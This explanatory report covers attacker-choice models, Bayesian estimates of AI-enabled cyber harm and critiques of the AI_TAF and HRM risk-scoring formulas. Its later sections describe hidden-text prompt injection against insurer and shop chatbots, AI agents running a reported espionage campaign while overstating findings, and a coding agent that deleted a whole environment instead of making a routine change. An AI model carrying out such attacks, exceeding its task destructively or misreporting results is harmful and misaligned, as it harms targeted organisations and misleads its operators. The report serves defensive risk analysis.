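The decoy record would show the insurer who had attacked, but the insurer has to choose most of its defences before then, so it needs to estimate how likely people are to attack and what they would target. Attackers look for another target when defences improve, so past frequency is a worse guide to attacks than to floods, where it works reasonably well. If 71% of last year's attempts were aimed at customers' claims emails and the insurer now guards the emails better, 71% is a poor forecast for next year. Some analysts therefore model the attacker's choice instead of counting past attacks.

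### Security games

In a Stackelberg security game, the defender moves first and spreads a limited number of guards or checks over several targets. The attacker learns the odds of meeting a guard at each target, then picks one. The defender usually assigns the guards at random, since an attacker could simply walk around a fixed pattern. The value of a target to the attacker is:

value = chance of a guard × penalty + chance of no guard × reward

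Suppose the insurer's staff check a random 25% of the emails its AI assistant sends out. Stealing the claims emails is worth 5 points to the garage owner, and getting caught is worth −3. The expected value of trying to steal them is 0.25 × (−3) + 0.75 × 5 = 3. The billing key for the insurer's AI usage is worth 2 to him, and an archive of old leaflets is worth 0.

A perfectly rational attacker always takes the most valuable target, so he goes for the emails. If the insurer doubles its checks to 50%, the value of the emails falls to 1 and he switches to the key every time. Early security-game software, such as the ARMOR system at Los Angeles airport, assumed that attackers behave this way, but real people misjudge values, overlook options and act on hunches.

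### Quantal response

Quantal response is a model of imperfect choice. People are more likely to choose better options, but they sometimes choose worse ones. The probability that someone chooses option i is:

P(i) = exp(λUᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λUⱼ)

Uᵢ is the value of option i to the person choosing, and the denominator adds up the numerator's expression for every option. The parameter λ (lambda) sets how closely choices follow value. At λ = 0 people choose at random, and as λ grows they come closer to always choosing the best option.

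With λ = 1, the emails give exp(3), about 20.1, the key gives exp(2), about 7.4, and the leaflets give exp(0), which is 1. The total is 28.5, so the emails' share is 20.1 / 28.5, or 71%.

| Case | Claims emails | Billing key | Leaflets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values 3, 2, 0; λ = 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Values 3, 2, 0; λ = 0.5 | 55% | 33% | 12% |
| Values 3, 2, 0; λ = 1 | 71% | 26% | 4% |
| Values 3, 2, 0; λ = 2 | 88% | 12% | 0.2% |
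| Checks doubled: values 1, 2, 0; λ = 1 | 24% | 67% | 9% |

The last row shows displacement. The insurer did nothing to the key, yet its share of attacks rose from 26% to 67%.

These shares assume that the owner will attack something. Most garage owners will not, so the analyst should add "stay honest" as a fourth option. If honesty is worth 4 to him, doubling the insurer's checks cuts the chance of any attack from about 34% to 17%, while the chance that he targets the key rises only from 9% to 11%. An analyst who leaves out this option will conclude that the extra checks move attackers to other targets, when they mostly deter them.

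Duplicate options can also distort the result. If she lists the emails twice because two servers hold copies of them, their combined share at λ = 1 rises from 71% to 83%, although nothing about the attacker has changed.

### Tests with human players

The US Coast Guard has used quantal response to schedule patrols in the port of Boston. The system, described in *PROTECT*, was the first real deployment of the model that its developers knew of. The Coast Guard called the system a success, but attacks on ports are too rare for anyone to compare the predicted shares with attackers' actual choices.

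Laboratory games can provide more choices to study. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, had 547 people play 11,102 games online. In the basic version, three guards protected eight targets. Players saw the chance that each target was guarded and what they could win or lose there, then chose a target to attack.

Plain quantal response did badly. Its predictions fitted people's choices in only 8% of 100 versions of the game. The researchers then replaced the expected value with a simpler score:

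score = −9.85 × chance of a guard + 0.37 × reward + 0.15 × penalty

With this score in the same exponential formula, the predictions fitted 51% of the versions. Players seem to have reacted strongly to the guards. Raising a target's chance of being guarded by ten percentage points lowers its score by 0.985, which cuts the odds of choosing it over any other target by about 63%.

The researchers also tested 27 current and former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit. Defences based on the new score did better than those designed for a perfectly rational attacker in all 22 versions of the game, and the difference was statistically significant in 19. When they fitted the plain model to both groups, λ was 0.91 for the experts and 0.77 for online workers, which means the experts were more rational but still far from perfectly rational.

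The new model was also compared with MATCH, a method that was harder to beat. MATCH limits how much the defender can lose if the attacker makes an unexpected choice, without modelling the attacker's behaviour. Against online workers, the new model did significantly better than MATCH in 13 versions and worse in one. Against the experts, it did significantly better in six and worse in three. MATCH had beaten plain quantal response in earlier tests, so using a behavioural model that fits poorly can be worse than not modelling behaviour at all.

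In all 22 versions, the competing methods recommended clearly different defences, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary cases. Players also had to attack something, knew the exact odds and risked only a small bonus, whereas the garage owner has to guess the odds and could lose his business.

Other experiments also found that perfect rationality describes people poorly. In *Improving Resource Allocation Strategies Against Human Adversaries in Security Games*, Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013) found that behavioural models fit players' choices better than perfect rationality did. *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games* reports that combining the 2013 score with prospect theory, a psychological account of decisions under risk, improved predictions. But players did not distort probabilities in the way prospect theory predicts.

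### What happens if λ is wrong?

In *Beyond Best Response*, Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026) tested quantal response on models of computer networks with decoys, using simulated attackers. The defender assumed one value of λ and faced an attacker with another. In all 144 comparisons, planning for an imperfect attacker beat planning for a perfect one, even when the assumed λ was far from the attacker's.

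In one network of 16 machines, though, the gain was at most half a point on a loss of about 77, and nearly all of it came from ties. The standard method makes several targets equally attractive, then assumes that an indifferent attacker will pick the one that suits the defender best. When the researchers used an older scoring system for the same machines' flaws, the defender expected a loss of 63 because of this assumption but suffered one of about 80. This mistake is easy to make wherever a company runs several copies of the same server. The standard method did slightly better against attackers who nearly always chose the best target.

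Rahman and colleagues suggest λ = 5 as a default when there are no data, and cite laboratory values between 0.5 and 2. An analyst can't simply copy these values, because λ depends on the units in which payoffs are measured. If she multiplies every payoff by ten, she must divide λ by ten to get the same probabilities. Payoffs in the laboratory games ran from −10 to 10, while a successful attack in the simulated networks could earn about 100 points. The same λ therefore implies that an attacker chooses the option with the highest payoff much more consistently in the simulations than in the laboratory.

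### Adversarial risk analysis

Security games usually assume that each side knows what the other wants. But the insurer doesn't know what stolen emails are worth to a garage owner, or how likely he thinks he is to succeed. In 2009, Ríos Insua, Ríos and Banks proposed adversarial risk analysis for cases where the defender lacks this knowledge, and *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (2020) surveys the work that followed. In this method, the defender treats the attacker's decision as uncertain and works through it from the attacker's point of view.

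1. She writes down his options, what he could gain or lose, and what he might believe about his chances.
2. She replaces each unknown with a range of values and says how probable each value is.
3. She draws one value for each unknown, works out what an attacker with those values would do, and repeats this many times. The share of draws in which he attacks is her estimate of the probability.
4. She does the same for each defence she is considering and chooses the one with the best expected result for her.

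A small version fits on paper. The insurer's analyst thinks the emails could bring the owner $5,000, $20,000 or $80,000, and that he puts his chance of success at 10%, 30% or 60%. If the insurer catches him, he loses $25,000 of business. She treats the nine combinations as equally likely. He attacks if:

chance × gain > (1 − chance) × $25,000

This is true of three combinations, so the probability of an attack is 33%. If the insurer announces that it now strips hidden text from uploads and he halves his estimate of success, only one combination is left, and the probability falls to 11%.

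To find the expected loss, she needs his real chance of success, which may differ from what he believes. Over 24 attempts, his chance is 38% if each works 2% of the time, and 11% if the filter cuts that rate to 0.5%. If a leak would cost the insurer $500,000, the expected loss is about $64,000 without the filter (0.33 × 0.38 × $500,000) and $6,300 with it. If she had left the probability of an attack at one third, she would have put the loss with the filter at about $19,000 and undervalued the filter by nearly $13,000.

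The owner might also try to guess what the analyst expects him to do, and she might try to allow for his guess. This reasoning could go on indefinitely, so she has to stop after a level or two.

In machine-learning security, *Adversarial classification* (2018) applies the method to classifiers whose inputs an attacker can change. A spammer, for example, may add harmless words to get a message past a filter. The defender considers which original messages the spammer could have turned into the one that arrived, and how likely he was to make each change given what he would gain. A harmless-looking message can still count as probable spam if disguising it would have taken little effort. *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks* (2020) also draws on adversarial risk analysis. The protection depends on the defender having thought of the change the attacker makes, but an attacker can hide an instruction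 in a repair estimate several pages long in far more ways than anyone could list.

### A model in dollars

Analysts often organise such calculations as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. *A Bayesian-network-based cybersecurity adversarial risk analysis framework with numerical examples* (2021) does this for adversarial risk analysis. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses Bayesian networks to estimate how much more damage criminals and states could do to other organisations with the help of AI.

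They modelled nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, with RAND's attacker classes as inputs. For each scenario they estimated four quantities:

annual harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They estimated an attack's chance of success by breaking it into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, such as getting into the network, gaining higher privileges, copying data and encrypting files. They assumed that every step must succeed, estimated the chance of each one given success at the step before, and multiplied these chances together. Long attacks therefore often fail even when each step is likely to succeed. For example, three steps with chances of 90%, 90% and 80% give an overall chance of about 65%.

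One scenario is ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. Without AI, Murray and colleagues estimated ten criminal groups, each making 200 attempts a year, with a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million in damage each time:

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The figure of ten groups rests on several guesses. The researchers started with 700 "affiliates", criminals who use ransomware supplied by someone else. They assumed that about 200 were groups of the right size and that 40% of those attacked companies of this size. Of the remaining 80, they assumed that 40% both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of those broke in through a software flaw. They called the evidence for the share that both stole and encrypted data unclear, and other reports they cite found data theft in 83% to 96% of ransomware cases. Those reports may not measure the same thing,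 but using 90% instead would give 21 groups and more than double the estimated annual harm.

### Expert and language-model estimates

No records show how AI changes each quantity, so the researchers asked experts. They approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part in a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, discuss their reasons and then estimate again. The experts estimated how quantities such as the number of attempts would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a given task from one of two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two.

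*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, estimates that this work takes up to a month part-time for a single risk model. The human experts therefore covered only the ransomware scenario above. For the other eight, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated the effect of AI while playing the role of five different cybersecurity experts, and one human specialist checked for implausible answers.

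On the scenario that both groups assessed, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied together, and the humans' estimate of the increase in total harm was sometimes more than ten times the model's. The five simulated experts also disagreed less than the real ones, possibly only because one model simulated all five.

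Neither the humans nor the language model were fully consistent. One human gave a value that was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently without noticing. The language model sometimes predicted less harm from an AI that could solve harder tasks.

### Carrying the uncertainty through

Murray and colleagues fitted a curve to every expert's best guess and range for each quantity, then ran a Monte Carlo simulation. This retains the uncertainty that multiplying the best guesses would hide. The computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from that expert's curves, multiplies the values and repeats. Drawing all the values from the same expert keeps related estimates together, since someone who expects many attackers may also expect more of them to succeed.

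For the ransomware scenario, 100,000 draws from the simulated experts gave a most likely annual harm of about $103 million with the best AI of late 2025. The 5th percentile was $8.8 million and the 95th was $1.75 billion, about 200 times as much.

AI raised the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing. No single one of the four quantities explained the increase across all the scenarios. In espionage by top states and ransomware against large companies, the expected harm fell. The language model's rationale was that AI tools of the time could slow such attackers down or mislead them. But its ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, and removing the long upper tail lowers an average even if nothing else changes, so at least part of the fall is an artefact of the method.

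Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. They leave out how defenders would respond to AI-assisted attacks, and they estimate the number of attackers directly instead of deriving it from attackers' choices. If companies improved their backups and ransomware gangs moved on to other crimes, someone would have to re-estimate the inputs.

### What guessed numbers are worth

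Nobody can check most of these forecasts against outcomes, because the catastrophes they describe have not occurred. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 22 experts, identifies this as a basic difficulty. Three of its eleven authors also worked on the 2025 model. The report warns that extra detail can create false precision, and that most current models treat their inputs as independent when they rarely are. A model with ten inputs has 45 pairs that might be related. Using language models to estimate the risks of language models is also circular.

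They see more promise in rankings, because two models may give very different estimates of annual damage and still rank the same defence first. In the example with three targets, the emails are the most likely target at any λ above zero, followed by the key and then the leaflets. A wrong λ changes only the gaps between their probabilities, but a wrong estimate of a target's value can change the order. If the key is worth 3.5 to the owner instead of 2, it becomes the most likely target. The analyst should therefore study what attackers want before she worries about λ.

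Even with guessed numbers, she can decide whether the filter is worthwhile by calculating how far off they could be before the answer changed. The filter reduced the insurer's expected loss by about $58,000 a year. If it costs $20,000 a year, it pays for itself as long as a leak would cost more than about $173,000, so she doesn't need to know whether the true figure is $400,000 or $600,000. She should repeat the calculation for the probability of an attack, the number she is least sure of, to find how low it can go before the filter stops being worthwhile.

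A ranked scale is the better choice when she only has to decide which threat to test first, or when her evidence is only good enough to say that one outcome is more likely than another. She can't use it to decide whether a $20,000 filter is worth buying. She can count the estimates that garages upload and measure how often hidden text works, so she should keep both as numbers. Her 33% probability that the owner will try came from nine combinations she made up, and if she reports it at all, she should include them.

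## How do the findings change the threat list and the risk score?

An analyst whose evidence doesn't support probabilities still has to use what she has learned about people in the assessment. She can add threats to the list or change the scores of threats already on it. In both HRM, a framework for organisations' IT in general, and AI_TAF, which covers AI systems, the assessor profiles people before assessing threats and uses the results mainly to change scores.

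### From a behaviour to a threat

This table shows threats that findings about the online shop's chatbot could add to the list. The findings are invented for illustration, and each leads to one threat.

| Who | What the analyst learned | Threat to add | Rating it affects most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Customers who ask the chatbot about refunds rarely open the refund page before sending goods back | A wrong answer leads customers to return goods that the shop will not refund | Impact |
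| Operator | The administrator skips the preview for about half of her edits to the help pages | The chatbot repeats a mistyped or out-of-date rule until someone complains | Likelihood |
| Attacker | People elsewhere have hidden instructions in documents that AI systems read, and anyone can post a review on the shop's site | A review makes the chatbot reveal another customer's order | Likelihood |

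A behaviour goes on the threat list only once the analyst has added what could go wrong, which part of the system it would affect and who would be harmed. The administrator's habit, for example, harms nobody as long as her edits are correct. If the analyst can't name a harm, the finding stays in the analyst's notes.

People seldom describe their experience as a list of threats. *Human-Centered Threat Modeling in Practice* (2025) reports how researchers identify threats from people's accounts. One researcher had asked participants what privacy meant to them, and they said almost nothing. Researchers more often asked about bad experiences, uncomfortable situations or things people disliked about a system. They also asked what people did to protect themselves, because the answers revealed what people felt they had to defend against. One researcher stressed the need to learn which risks are most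 severe for the people concerned. The shop could use such answers when it scores impact, since a customer may mind a stranger seeing her address far more than losing a refund.

In AI_TAF's worked example, the assessor takes the shop's threats from the OWASP AI Exchange, a public catalogue of AI threats and defences. The assessor lists six attacks and one bias that the model inherits from its training data. The list leaves out anything the administrator might do wrong, even though the assessor had already rated her, and the possibility that a customer believes a wrong answer. The gap is more in the example than in the method, because AI_TAF tells assessors to include social threats such as phishing and notes that these may vary with the maturity of the organisation's teams.

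### How AI_TAF scores a threat

The assessor gives each threat three scores from 1 to 5. For likelihood, 1 means once every ten years and 5 means twice a year. Vulnerability depends on how many of the available defences are missing. Impact depends on how badly the threat would affect the qualities that matter to the system's owners, which in the shop's case are robustness and fairness. The assessor then multiplies:

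risk = likelihood × vulnerability × impact

A product of 1 to 24 is a low risk, 25 to 50 medium, 51 to 75 high and 76 to 125 very high. The product only ranks threats, and *AI_TAF* warns that a score of 80 doesn't mean an 80% chance. Very different threats can also have the same score, because a likelihood of 5 with an impact of 1 gives the same result as a likelihood of 1 with an impact of 5. The assessor therefore reports the three components alongside the product.

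The assessor has not yet used the profiles of people. They affect the risk through two rules, each of which can move it by one level.

- **Team rule.** If the team responsible for the asset has at least "medium" maturity, the risk goes down one level. Otherwise it goes up one.
- **Attacker rule.** If the likely attackers have a higher level than the team, the risk goes up one level. If they have a lower level, it goes down one, and if the levels match, it stays the same.

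The attacker rule is optional, because many organisations have no good intelligence about who might attack them.

### The shop's chatbot, worked through

The shop's one administrator has high maturity. Investigations of earlier incidents suggest that its attackers have very high sophistication. One of the seven threats is overloading, in which someone sends so many requests that the chatbot slows down or crashes. The assessor expects this about once every five years (2), finds none of the recommended defences in place (5) and judges the impact to be moderate (3). Multiplying the three scores gives 30, a medium risk.

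The team rule lowers the risk from medium to low. The attackers outrank the administrator, so the attacker rule then adds a level. The final risk is high if the assessor adds that level to the original medium risk, but medium if she adds it to the team-adjusted risk.

The shop's managers have decided to treat very high risks immediately, postpone high ones until next year and accept the rest. The starting point therefore determines whether the shop ever protects its chatbot against overloading.

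The formula in *AI_TAF* applies the attacker's level to the original risk, and the published results mostly confirm this. Three threats in the final table begin as low, drop to "very low" under the team rule and end as medium, which is one level above the original risk but two above the adjusted one. Kioskli and colleagues repeat the formula in their later paper on trustSense, the questionnaire tool that produces the team scores.

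The table gives the final risk for overloading itself as "substantial", a level that doesn't exist on the risk scale. An administrator who took the entry literally would accept the risk because it was neither "high" nor "very high".

The table also misclassifies model extraction as very high, although its score of 32 falls in the medium band. Its vulnerability scores for data poisoning and model evasion differ from the ones the assessor had just assigned. The next table recalculates the risk for all seven threats from the assessor's own scores and the printed bands, and applies the attacker rule to the original risk. "Manipulation" covers misleading inputs, including prompts that get around restrictions, and "model inversion" means recovering private training data from a model's answers.

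| Threat | Product | Original risk | After team rule | After attacker rule | Decision | Published final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 | Very high | High | Very high | Treat now | Very high |
| Data poisoning | 5 × 3 × 4 = 60 | High | Medium | Very high | Treat now | Very high |
| Model evasion | 4 × 5 × 2 = 40 | Medium | Low | High | Next year | Medium |
| Model extraction | 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 | Medium | Low | High | Next year | Very high |
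| Overloading | 2 × 5 × 3 = 30 | Medium | Low | High | Next year | "Substantial" |
| Inherited bias | 1 × 5 × 4 = 20 | Low | Low | Medium | Accept | Medium |
| Model inversion | 1 × 4 × 4 = 16 | Low | Low | Medium | Accept | Medium |

With the published levels, the shop would decide differently on three of the seven threats. It would treat model extraction a year earlier and would never treat evasion or overloading. These errors are in an illustration and don't invalidate the method, but they show that an error of one level can easily change how the shop spends its money.

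Starting from the team-adjusted risk would also change the plan. The two rules would cancel each other out, so every decision would be the same as if the assessor had never scored anyone. The shop would treat manipulation now and data poisoning next year, and accept the other five threats.

### What the two rules reward

Most small shops have no intelligence about their attackers. If this shop had none, the assessor would stop after the team rule, and the shop would treat nothing this year. Because its administrator is good at her job, it would put off treating manipulation until next year, even though manipulation has the worst possible score, 125 out of 125. The shop expects manipulation twice a year and has none of the recommended defences in place.

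The team rule is also lenient towards weak teams. AI_TAF has five levels of team maturity. The lowest raises the risk score, and the other four lower it. AI_TAF describes a team at "medium", the second-lowest level, as having "significant gaps", and recommends intensive workshops and strict limits on its access. Yet the rule lowers the risk score of everything this team looks after.

If the assessor scores the attackers, the adjustment for the team disappears from the result, because the attacker rule uses the original risk, not the adjusted one. The team's maturity then matters only in comparison with the attackers' sophistication. It is doubtful whether anyone can make that comparison, because nothing shows that "high" maturity matches "high" sophistication. An administrator's level depends on things such as responsibility, collaboration and following policy, while an attacker's depends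 on skill and persistence.

Each rule also moves every threat in the same direction, because the shop has only one administrator and one attacker score. The people scores can therefore change how many threats the shop treats, but not which one it treats first. They also raise the risk of inherited bias from low to medium because the attackers are very sophisticated, although a model can inherit bias from its training data without an attacker.

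Some of the adjustment may count the same fact twice. A careful administrator will probably have installed more defences, which already lowers the vulnerability score. Likewise, if the assessor estimates likelihood from past incidents, the attackers' skill has already affected the number of incidents.

The team score is more useful when the assessor chooses defences. AI_TAF links each level of maturity to measures for the team, whatever happens to the risk level. A team with partial maturity gets structured training, mentoring and a policy on access and logging. A team at the lowest level has to retrain under supervision and needs special permission to access the model. The scoring procedure doesn't suit the shop, though, because the assessor is supposed to rate teams anonymously in workshops, which is impossible when the team is one person.

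### HRM and the weakest user

Kioskli, Seralidou and Polemi (2024) set out the other framework in a preprint, *A Practical Human-Centric Risk Management (HRM) Methodology*. It is meant for small and medium-sized organisations. The assessor lists the assets, maps how they connect and records who uses each one. Users fill in anonymous questionnaires about their security habits, personality and social behaviour, and the assessor profiles likely attackers from past attacks. Only then does she identify threats. She calculates the risk of each as:

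risk = threat × vulnerability × impact × attacker score ÷ user score

The first three terms correspond to AI_TAF's likelihood, vulnerability and impact. Both people scores use the same scale of 10, 8, 5, 2 and 0. The user score is the lowest score among the people who use the asset.

Taking the lowest score is sensible because a phishing email only has to fool one person, and an average could hide one careless user among nine careful ones. But the rest of the arithmetic often works against the method's purpose. The table shows the factor by which the people scores multiply the ordinary risk.

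| | Weakest user 10 | Weakest user 5 | Weakest user 2 | Weakest user 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacker 10** | 1 | 2 | 5 | Undefined |
| **Attacker 5** | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | Undefined |
| **Attacker 2** | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | Undefined |
| **Attacker 0** | 0 | 0 | 0 | Undefined |

In the right-hand column, the assessor would have to divide by zero, so the formula fails for the users who most need attention. It will fail often in a large organisation, because the assessor always takes the lowest score. If 2% of staff belong in the bottom group, an asset with 100 users has about an 87% chance of including at least one of them.

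A less obvious problem is that a zero for the attacker makes the whole risk score zero, however bad the weakness is. This matters for accidents, which have no attacker. In the preprint's example of a healthcare business, one threat is a doctor or nurse deleting patient data by mistake. An assessor might reasonably enter 0 for the attacker, and the score for losing the data would then be zero. Entering 1 would leave the product of the other factors unchanged, but the scale doesn't include 1.

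The formula works better when both scores are above zero. It raises the risk if the attacker outscores the weakest user and lowers it otherwise. AI_TAF's attacker rule is similar, but its adjustment is far smaller. A threat with an ordinary score of 20 rises to 100 if the attacker scores 10 and the weakest user 2. If those two scores are swapped, a threat that starts at 100 falls to 20. The attacker's and weakest user's scores can therefore outweigh what the assessor knows about how often an attack happens and how much harm it does.

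The healthcare example leaves out the attacker score because the OWASP calculator it uses already accounts for the attacker's skill and motive. Kioskli and colleagues use the calculator to rate the risk of unauthorised access, which comes out as "high", and say they would then divide its score by the lowest user score. One doctor in the example has a score of 2, low enough for HRM to prescribe awareness training. If hers is the lowest score, the division halves the risk, so a clinic that had not assessed its doctors would get a higher risk score than one that had found this weakness.

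An assessor could repair this version by treating an ordinary user, with a score of 5, as neutral and multiplying the risk by 5 ÷ user score. A score of 2 would then raise the risk by a factor of 2.5, and a score of 10 would halve it. The bottom group would need a score of about 1 instead of 0, to avoid dividing by zero. The formula would then correctly assign more risk to weaker users, but nobody has measured whether a weak user makes an attack 2.5 times as dangerous or 1.2 times.

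Two of the eight users in the example are patients. If a patient has the lowest score for the records system, training the staff will not change the risk, even if it prevents most mistakes.

### The journal version and its reviews

The division by zero remained in Kioskli, Seralidou and Polemi (2025) after peer review. The journal also published the reviewers' comments, and neither reviewer mentions the error. One asked where the numbers came from, such as why the attackers' skill was 6 and who had decided this. The same reviewer asked for a full calculation of the HRM score, with its value and its place on the scale.

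In response, the journal version adds a list of inputs, with values for the attacker's skill, motive, opportunity and size and an assumed user score of 8. It concludes that the risk is high but does not give a total. The user score of 8 conflicts with the doctor's score, which is still 2 elsewhere in the article. The method calls for the lowest score, so using the doctor's would make the result at least four times as high.

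The other reviewer asked whether anyone would verify the model. Kioskli and colleagues added that they plan empirical studies and pilot projects. They also conceded that the profiles are only as accurate as the data and psychological evaluations used to build them, and that organisations with few resources may struggle to apply the whole method.

*AI_TAF* describes the team scores and the one-level adjustment as heuristic, and notes that the distance between "high" and "moderate" need not equal the distance between any other two levels. Its scale for teams still has to be settled in workshops. The paper leaves real-world pilots to future work and acknowledges that the shop is a much simpler case than a hospital or a bank.

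### Has anyone tested the scores since?

The closest thing to a later test is the trustSense pilot at a European healthcare provider, where simulated incident data suggested attackers of "moderate" sophistication. Kioskli and colleagues conclude that the tool makes risk assessments more realistic, but they don't report changing any risk levels, so the pilot tested the questionnaire but not the rules.

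With the pilot's figures, the change in risk would depend on how the assessor rounds. If "moderate" is the third of five levels, the technical team's score of 3.9 outranks the attackers when she rounds it up, and the risk would fall by one level. If she rounds it down, the team only matches the attackers and the risk would stay the same.

AI_TAF is part of FAITH, a four-year EU-funded research project. *Fostering Artificial Intelligence Trust for Humans towards the optimization of trustworthiness*, a progress report on CORDIS, the European Commission's research site, covers the project up to June 2025. By then the team had released a first version of the framework with more than 50 measures of trustworthiness, refined it in workshops and dry runs, and started pilots in seven fields, including healthcare, education and wastewater treatment. The project's publications listed on CORDIS include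 no results from the pilots.

Even good results may be weak evidence about the shop's chatbot. ATC built TrustGuard, a checklist tool for FAITH's risk assessors. ATC's *Towards a human-centric AI Trustworthiness Assessment Framework* says many trustworthiness assessment frameworks still have difficulty with generative AI, whose risks include false content and misuse.

A proper test would compare the risk ratings with later incidents. Two groups of assessors could rate the same systems, one with people scores and one without. A year or two later, researchers could check which group's high-risk threats had led to more incidents. Nobody appears to have done this for either framework. An independent test would be more convincing, because the same small group of researchers, most of them at the company trustilio, developed HRM, AI_TAF and trustSense.

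### Writing behaviour down as assumptions

A simpler way for analysts to use what they know about people is to write it down as an assumption next to the threat it affects. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* defines an assumption in threat analysis as a statement about the system or its setting that may or may not be true. Analysts use assumptions to argue that a threat exists and to decide which defences come first.

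*Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) describes how two teams did this in an industrial case study. One used STRIDE, which checks a diagram for six kinds of threat, and the other used a variant called eSTRIDE. When the teams cut threats from their lists, they reread their assumptions aloud to make sure they weren't dropping anything important. In the transcripts, the teams also tended to mention assumptions close to when they found a high-priority threat. That doesn't prove that the assumptions helped, since people may explain themselves more when a threat is serious, and there were only two teams. The study does show that working engineers can use written assumptions without a scoring system.

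For the shop's administrator, an entry might look like this.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | The administrator previews nine out of ten edits to the help pages |
| Evidence | She said so in an interview |
| Threat it affects | The chatbot repeats a wrong refund rule |
| If it is false | The threat becomes more frequent |
| Check | Compare the edit log with the preview log every month |

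The analyst can go on to put the behaviour into the score it actually affects. Suppose the administrator makes 50 edits a year, one in 25 contains a serious mistake, and a preview would catch it. If she skips a tenth of the previews, a mistake gets through about once every five years:

50 × 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.2 a year

That is a likelihood of 2 on AI_TAF's scale. Multiplying it by 5 for having no other defence and by 3 for a moderate impact gives 30, a medium risk that the shop would accept. But if the logs show that she skips half of the previews, a mistake gets through once a year. The likelihood is then 4 and the product is 60, a high risk, so the shop would plan a fix for next year. An obvious fix is that the software could block the publication of any page that nobody has previewed.

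The administrator may be just as responsible, resilient and cooperative in both cases. One habit changed the risk, and it affects only one of the eight threats. A colleague who doubts the result can check the 50 edits or the one in 25, which is much easier than disputing a maturity score of "high".

Written assumptions can pile up until nobody rereads them, and a false one can remove a real threat from the list. They are also hard to compare across many systems, so a bank with 200 AI systems might reasonably use team scores to decide which ones an analyst should visit first, as long as no risk is rated lower just because a team scored well. The shop has one chatbot and one administrator, so its analyst can skip the score and read the edit log.

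## What changes when people act through AI agents, or agents act on their own?

The shop's administrator, the insurer's clerk and the garage owner have so far done everything themselves. Any of them could now give the work to an AI agent, a system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. If the person gives the agent a harmful aim, the analyst still has an attacker to profile. But an agent can also do harm that nobody asked for, and then the analyst has a record of actions but no person who chose them.

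### Attacks that people delegate

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code agents against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. The group had the highest risk score of any attacker in Guru and colleagues' study of banned accounts.

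Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. People still decided which organisations to attack, when to move from studying a network to breaking in, whether to use stolen passwords, and which data to take. In one example, the agents worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. The person therefore supplied at most about a seventh of the total time, based on a ten-minute review of a one-hour run.

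Anthropic worked out this split from the pace and volume of requests to Claude. It excludes anything the group planned in a meeting or did with other software, so the human share may have been larger. For an analyst, the decisions people still made themselves matter more than the percentage. Motive, patience and fear of getting caught can still affect those decisions, so evidence about what a group wants and whom it tends to target is as useful as before.

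The attackers also had to check Claude's results, because it often overstated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that did not work. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but its evidence came from 2025 models.

By September 2026, Anthropic reported that every class of attacker it investigated was working this way. People generally still set the targets and reviewed what the agents stole. In the Russian espionage operation, people stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions. The Changsha team's agents kept collecting material and looking for software flaws while the team was away. Some criminals had little direct understanding of the networks they stole from and left the details to the AI.

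### Clues that lose their value

Commands that arrive at all hours may now come from one person with a scheduled job, where an investigator might once have guessed that several people were working in shifts. Skill is a poor clue for the same reason. The choice of tool is also a poor clue, because 80% of the attackers in Guru and colleagues' study had misused Claude Code. The name on the account can mislead too, because some attackers, including the French-speaking hacktivist, run their agents on stolen keys.

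Pace can still help identify automation. In the 2025 campaign, requests arrived at a sustained rate of several per second, faster than anyone could type. This is good evidence that software was doing the work, but it doesn't show how many people were behind the campaign or how much they knew.

Guru and colleagues matched all 13,873 actions in their data to MITRE ATT&CK, the standard catalogue of attack techniques, but it had no code for an agent that links the steps together and decides what to try next. Two attacks can therefore have the same codes even if one took a team of specialists and the other took one person and an agent.

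Agents weaken limits on access less than limits on skill and time. Suppose the garage owner has an agent that improves his hidden text by practising on other assistants, and this raises the success rate of each upload from 2% to 6%. His chance of at least one leak in 24 attempts rises from 38% to 77%. But the agent can't easily give him more attempts, because a garage that normally sends eight estimates a month would attract attention if it sent 800. The insurer's analyst should expect her ratings of his skill and free time to go out of date long before her count of his uploads does.

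### Harm that nobody asked for

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) cites a coding agent at Amazon Web Services that had a routine change to make but instead deleted and rebuilt the whole environment, causing a 13-hour outage. The agent had legitimate access and no one meant any harm, so an analyst looking for an attacker would not have found one.

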